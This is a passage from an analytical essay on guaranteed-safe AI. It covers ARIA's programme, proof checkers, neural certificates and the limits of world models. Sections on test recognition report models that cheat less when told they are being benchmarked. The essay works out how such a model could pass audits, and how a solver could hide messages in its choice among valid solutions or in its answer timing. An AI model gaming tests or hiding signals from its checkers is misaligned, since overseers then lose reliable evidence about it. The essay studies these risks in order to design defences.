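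Late in 2025, before the programme could run the main demonstrations, ARIA announced that it was moving away from the programme's machine-learning work, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. It redirected the money to the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though projects from the first round could finish.

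Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published under the old title in May 2026. General-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, which made better tools a more useful investment than specialized AI systems to use them. An international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving on to energy, transport and supply chains as the tools mature.

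ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which software with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. The work needed to prove software secure grew quickly with its size, but AI might now do most of it.

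Software is much easier to model than a refinery because the rules of a programming language are exact and a program doesn't wear out like a valve. Even so, attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. The cybersecurity projects should be a good test of whether AI can produce proofs at scale, but they will provide little evidence about world models that have to predict physical plants or people.

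The first round of physical projects was mostly preparation. One of them, at Oxford, worked on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in British homes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that groups of AI agents can learn to do this by trial and error, but that grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the project ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Clinical trials were another intended application.

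ARIA reports the most about a logistics project led by a start-up called HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and identified the most promising uses for a safeguarded AI system. It is now working with companies to build and test some of these uses. The project is at a stage like Dantzig's when he had data on 500 foods but hadn't yet tried a diet based on them.

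## Where the comparison breaks down

ARIA's first projects have mostly produced models and plans, so the best evidence about guaranteed-safe AI still comes from refineries, aircraft and timetables. Its relevance depends on how closely a frontier model working on an open-ended problem resembles a solver working on a refinery. The two differ in several ways, and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have answers to most of these differences.

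### A solver that can recognize a test

The simplex method takes a list of numbers and returns another. The paint factory's manager could test it fairly on invented figures before trusting it with real ones, because the program has no information about where its figures come from. The engineers in Kumar and Garrabrant's example also hoped for a fair test when they ran their transit planner on an invented city.

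A frontier model has learned from vast amounts of human writing, and it can sometimes tell a test from real use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during test conversations, and a second AI model judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that the second model judged this to be so in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, and complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how this awareness changes what the model does.

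peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the change in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model had a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

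Suppose an auditor runs ten tests and passes a system only if it cheats in none of them. If the tests look like ordinary work, a system that cheats 34% of the time has a 1.6% chance of passing. If the system recognizes the tests and cheats in only 7% of them, its chance of passing is 48%.

peralice also ran into the audit problem directly. A grading program had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and from the model's own account of them it seemed that the grader was wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

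### What a proof checker covers

The usual reply is that a sound checker gives the same result whoever found the proof. If a frontier model gave the factory's manager the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, she would check them with the same sum as before. Even if the model had guessed that this was a test, or was trying to mislead her, the sum would still show that no plan earns more than 11.

This holds for the certificate, but not for anything people accept without checking, such as the pigment figures, the specification or the explanation that comes with the plan. peralice's grader looked at the solutions themselves, while a person who read only the explanation would have agreed with the model.

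A checker also leaves the solver free to choose among all the plans that pass. Suppose a specification lets each of 100 schools start at either 8:00 or 8:05. It then permits $2^{100}$ timetables, and the choice among them could carry a hidden message of 100 bits, or about 21 letters. An ordinary solver has the same freedom but does not use it to communicate. A frontier model could in principle use it to signal to a person or to another copy of itself, and the checker would pass any of these timetables.

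Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes closing this channel by also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. For the paint factory, that proof takes one more line. A plan can earn 11 only if it uses all 4 tonnes of tank space and sells all 3 tonnes of exterior paint, and only the plan (3, 1) does both. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, Ammann would limit how much information the choice can carry. A commenter on her reply points out that an AI system could still send information through the time it takes to answer.

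A specification that must single out one plan also takes more work to write. A list of forbidden outcomes nearly always leaves many plans open, so the people writing it would also have to rank those plans, which is the part Dantzig and Boston got wrong.

Better AI makes this difference larger. A more capable model is likely to have more information about its auditors, and more people will rely on its explanations because they can't follow the work themselves.

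### When AI writes the problem

People wrote nearly all the objectives and constraints in earlier control engineering and operations research, but in the gatekeeper procedure, AI systems also draft the world model and the specification.

Suppose the manager asks a language model to formulate her problem and mentions that the factory sells 3 tonnes of exterior paint a week. The model might write $x\le 3$, which is right if 3 tonnes is the most that customers will buy, or $x=3$, which is right if the factory has to fill an order for 3 tonnes. With 6 kilograms of pigment, the plan (3, 1) is optimal under both formulations, and the same certificate proves it. If a delivery fails and the factory has only 2 kilograms, the best plan under the first formulation is to make 2 tonnes of exterior paint and no interior paint, while the second has no solution. A test that compares answers for a normal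 week would pass both formulations, even though only one can match what she meant.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. He writes about software, where people increasingly accept AI-written code without reading it. He argues that AI should help people write down what the code must do, so that other programs can check whether it does. The central difficulty is that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

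In one of his examples, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, even though a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, much as a robot that never opened its hatch satisfied the specification for deliveries.

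An automated test caught the omission by taking an example with a known answer, altering the answer, and checking whether the specification rejected the altered version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the answer is 2, 3. The specification should have rejected an empty list but accepted it. Across the evaluation, such tests found three specifications that the experts had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

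The test needs examples with known answers, which are easy to supply for lists. For an electricity grid, the useful examples would be the unusual situations that people forget to write down, and there may be nobody who knows the right answers to those in advance.

People can also answer questions about cases where drafts give different results. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their results differ, and has the user say which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. In the paint factory example, the same method would lead to a question about the week with 2 kilograms of pigment.

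The results are still uneven. Conditions that language models wrote caught one in eight faults in a collection of real faults from large Java projects. AI does better where a written standard already exists. Lahiri describes a system that turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into verified programs for reading them.

Better AI should narrow this difference considerably. GPT-4 already wrote much better conditions than its predecessor, and today's models are far ahead of GPT-4. A model that has learned from human writing may have an advantage over the older practice, because it can fill in what people leave out because it seems too obvious. It would probably have limited the salt in Dantzig's diet without being asked. It would have had more trouble with Boston's timetable, since many families didn't know what they would object to until they saw the new times.

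### How large a system neural certificates can cover

In guaranteed-safe AI, the capable controllers would probably be neural networks. Researchers have tried to give such controllers the kinds of proof described earlier, often by training a second network, called a *neural certificate*, to serve as the barrier function or Lyapunov function. Training samples only some states, but the certificate's condition must hold in all of them, so the trained certificate is only a guess until a separate program proves that the condition holds.

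Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, identify this proof as the main computational bottleneck. The proof gets harder as the network grows and the plant has more state variables. Their method computes simple upper and lower limits for the network over a small region of states and divides the region wherever the limits are too loose. It can handle larger networks than methods that analyze the network exactly.

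One of the largest plants with a proved result is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, described by ten state variables. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained its controller and certificate together in under ten minutes. They proved that the controller makes different flight paths converge within a ten-dimensional region. To cover a region in a single pass, their program checks $2^n$ corner cases for a plant with $n$ state variables, or 1,024 for this quadrotor.

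Other methods take longer or handle only smaller systems. For a simpler quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that checking one condition took between one and two hours, though a second algorithm was much faster. An older solver, dReal, hit a one-hour limit in two of four trials on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end. For plants with random noise, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives full guarantees in up to five dimensions.

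A full quadrotor model has twelve state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trained a controller for such a model, but verification was difficult even for six-dimensional plants. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a twelve-variable quadrotor among its test problems, but addresses the easier question of whether the aircraft, starting from a small set of states, reaches roughly the right height within 50 time steps. By contrast, the barrier functions and safe sets of earlier sections are meant to keep a plant safe indefinitely.

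Even two state variables can be difficult when the task is noisy and has several stages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that had to cross a floor plan of nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed every step. They couldn't certify one controller for the whole trip. They then split it into legs between rooms and allowed up to four hours for each leg. The proved chance of success was 72.3% for one leg and 61.5% for a leg that could follow it. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of only 44% for completing both legs. The true rate may be far higher, but the guarantee falls far short of the sample specification in the previous section, which limits the probability of harm to one in 10,000.

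By comparison, the largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey handled 603 outputs, without a proof of this kind. More computing power alone won't close the gap. If the work grows as $2^n$, a computer twice as fast can handle one more state variable, and one a thousand times faster can handle about ten more.

Better methods, such as splitting the plant into parts, could achieve much more. A plant with 60 state variables would need about $10^{18}$ corner checks as a whole, but six parts with ten variables each would need 6,144 in total, plus a proof that the parts don't destabilize one another. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* to verify high-dimensional systems that the same kind of solver couldn't handle whole. Splitting works best when the parts affect each other weakly. The earlier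 *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) learned certificates for the parts of large networks but acknowledged that it hadn't verified them.

Proponents also reply that a gatekeeper can check each move a frontier model proposes without proving anything about the model's billions of internal numbers. Ammann largely agrees with critics that nobody can reason formally about those numbers. The black-box version of Simplex also checks each proposed move, and its proof has to cover only a few steps ahead. This is much less work than certifying a controller in every state, provided a trustworthy backup exists.

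### Proofs that need no plant

Proof search itself has improved quickly. By the time Ammann wrote her reply, AI systems had gone from solving 26% to 63% of a standard set of formal mathematics problems in a year. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems with proofs that a computer can check. In September, for example, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

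Researchers now also use language models to find control certificates. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes a certificate, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it. The results in mathematics suggest that this approach could achieve a lot, because a clever formula may be far easier to check than a large neural network.

A theorem about equations needs no measurements, because the equations are its subject. The fluid-flow proof is valid mathematics even though it concerns a point where the model no longer describes the fluid, since no real fluid reaches an infinite speed. An engineer who wants a proof about a real pipe also has to show that the equations describe the flow in that pipe.

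The same gap exists in the benchmarks for neural certificates. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem in which a small neural network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, which simplifies the mathematics. A proof for this problem therefore applies to a controller connected to a network that approximates a model of a quadrotor.

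### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay against relying on formal verification for AI safety centres on the gap between proofs and the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to look for design errors in its landing system, but their proofs didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a broken transistor. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, by one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

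He considers the threats that worry AI safety researchers much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to measure a human body's starting state in enormous detail and then simulate the body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. If the claim is only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, nobody needs to know the exact temperature, and the starting state matters less too. The reachability analysis of the reactor treated stray heat this way. Another of her examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, but simulating it with three extra springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. However,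 nobody had proved a limit on the error of those springs, so the robot is better evidence for simple models than for guarantees.

For viruses, she suggests checking whether any protein a virus codes for could help it enter a human cell. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, is sceptical of proposals to prove DNA safe, and in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares them to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

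Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, describes a more modest plan in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is much closer to what engineers can already do, because the proof is about a machine and a list. The board would be responsible for judging the biology, and the proof would not catch a mistake in its list.

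Dickson also thought advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that a specification can include a probability of harm, as the sample specification does. The correction is fair, but a limit on that probability still holds only relative to the world model.

Dickson also objects that nobody can be sure the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. To address this, Ammann would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which can show that nobody has altered a program or a chip. They are less help with a plant full of valves and switches. The switch at Buncefield failed because a padlock was missing, and a signature on the switch's design would not have revealed that.

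### Measured plants and open-ended settings

The two sides disagree less about scope than they appear to. Ammann writes that guaranteed-safe AI suits well-understood, non-chaotic fields, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, since a world model may not cover effects that nobody knew about.

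Problems that depend on individual people are also a poor fit, in her view, unless their behaviour averages out. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 30% chance of using 1 kilowatt at a given moment. If they decide independently, total demand will almost certainly be within 140 kilowatts of 3,000, though nobody can predict what any one household will do. If something prompts them all at once, such as the end of a televised football match, demand could approach 10,000. A controller that sends every household a message may have the same effect, while one that charges batteries out of sight leaves their decisions independent.

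A commenter asked how anyone could write a cautious but useful model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can harm people, but admitted that nobody knows the number. A refinery's controller, by contrast, gets a new temperature reading every minute, and engineers can test how the plant responds.

In a comment on the same page, Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop behind the position paper, complains that advocates talk about closed and well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He would like to see a working demonstration.

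Ammann argues that the work is important because many narrow applications would add up. Secure software, power grids and water supplies would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. This is a good reason to pursue it, and it doesn't depend on solving every problem. But the engineering record is still evidence about grids and supply chains, with little bearing on other tasks. It would be useful to know what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover, as another commenter asked.

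Better AI could extend the range of fields that people can model. Dickson doubted that this would happen before AI itself became dangerous. He expected AI to help with proofs, which it has, but saw little sign that it would soon help with models and specifications. The progress in Lahiri's examples is a partial answer, though they are about software. For physical plants, the obstacle is often a lack of measurements. No AI system can tell whether the coefficient is 1.5 or 1.6 without data on how the reactor responds. Social settings may offer few chances to collect such data, and people may behave differently once they know they are being measured.

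### When the first failure is final

Dantzig spat out the bouillon and set a limit on it, and Boston withdrew its timetable. People could revise those plans because the failures were small and easy to see.

Suppose a new kind of system goes into service with 20 unknown faults. Each has a 5% chance of causing an accident in any given year, and engineers repair each fault after its first accident. On average, the system will have had eight accidents after ten years and have 12 faults left. After fifty years, one or two faults will remain, and the system will be much safer than when it started because people learned from the accidents. But if any single accident would end the enterprise, the same system has a 36% chance of surviving its first year and about one chance in 28,500 of surviving ten.

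Harmless trials are only a partial substitute. Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. They can run that many on a valve, but doing so is much harder with a system that has only one city to run. Trials also lose much of their value if the system can distinguish them from real use.

This is a strong argument for proofs, since a proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are likely to be inadequate when people or other AI systems are actively looking for ways to cause a failure. But a proof assumes that the world model and the specification are correct, and engineers have found many of the mistakes in both by running a plant and seeing what went wrong. Nobody could have found the reactor's wrong coefficient by rereading the proof. When a failure would be irreversible,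 engineers can't rely on this method to find the mistakes that the proof doesn't cover.

Ammann proposes checking before each move, as black-box Simplex does, that the system could still recover. This works for reactors and aircraft because engineers can build a backup that reverses a rise in temperature or a dive. It is hard to say what the backup would be for a virus that has escaped or a rumour that millions of people believe. The check also depends on the world model to identify which moves are reversible, and a small error in that model made the reactor's certified rescue fail.

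Engineers can reduce the risk by starting small. A new controller could manage the batteries of one district before it manages a country's, and many faults would appear while the damage was still tolerable. Mars landers offer a partial precedent, since a space agency cannot repeat a failed landing but can study the failure and build another lander. Small trials miss faults that appear only at full scale, and they would not show whether a system behaves well only while people can still switch it off.

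More computing power would allow more simulated trials, and better AI could search them for rare failures, as researchers did with prototypes of ACAS X. Both would reveal more of the faults that the simulation contains, but not those caused by something it leaves out.
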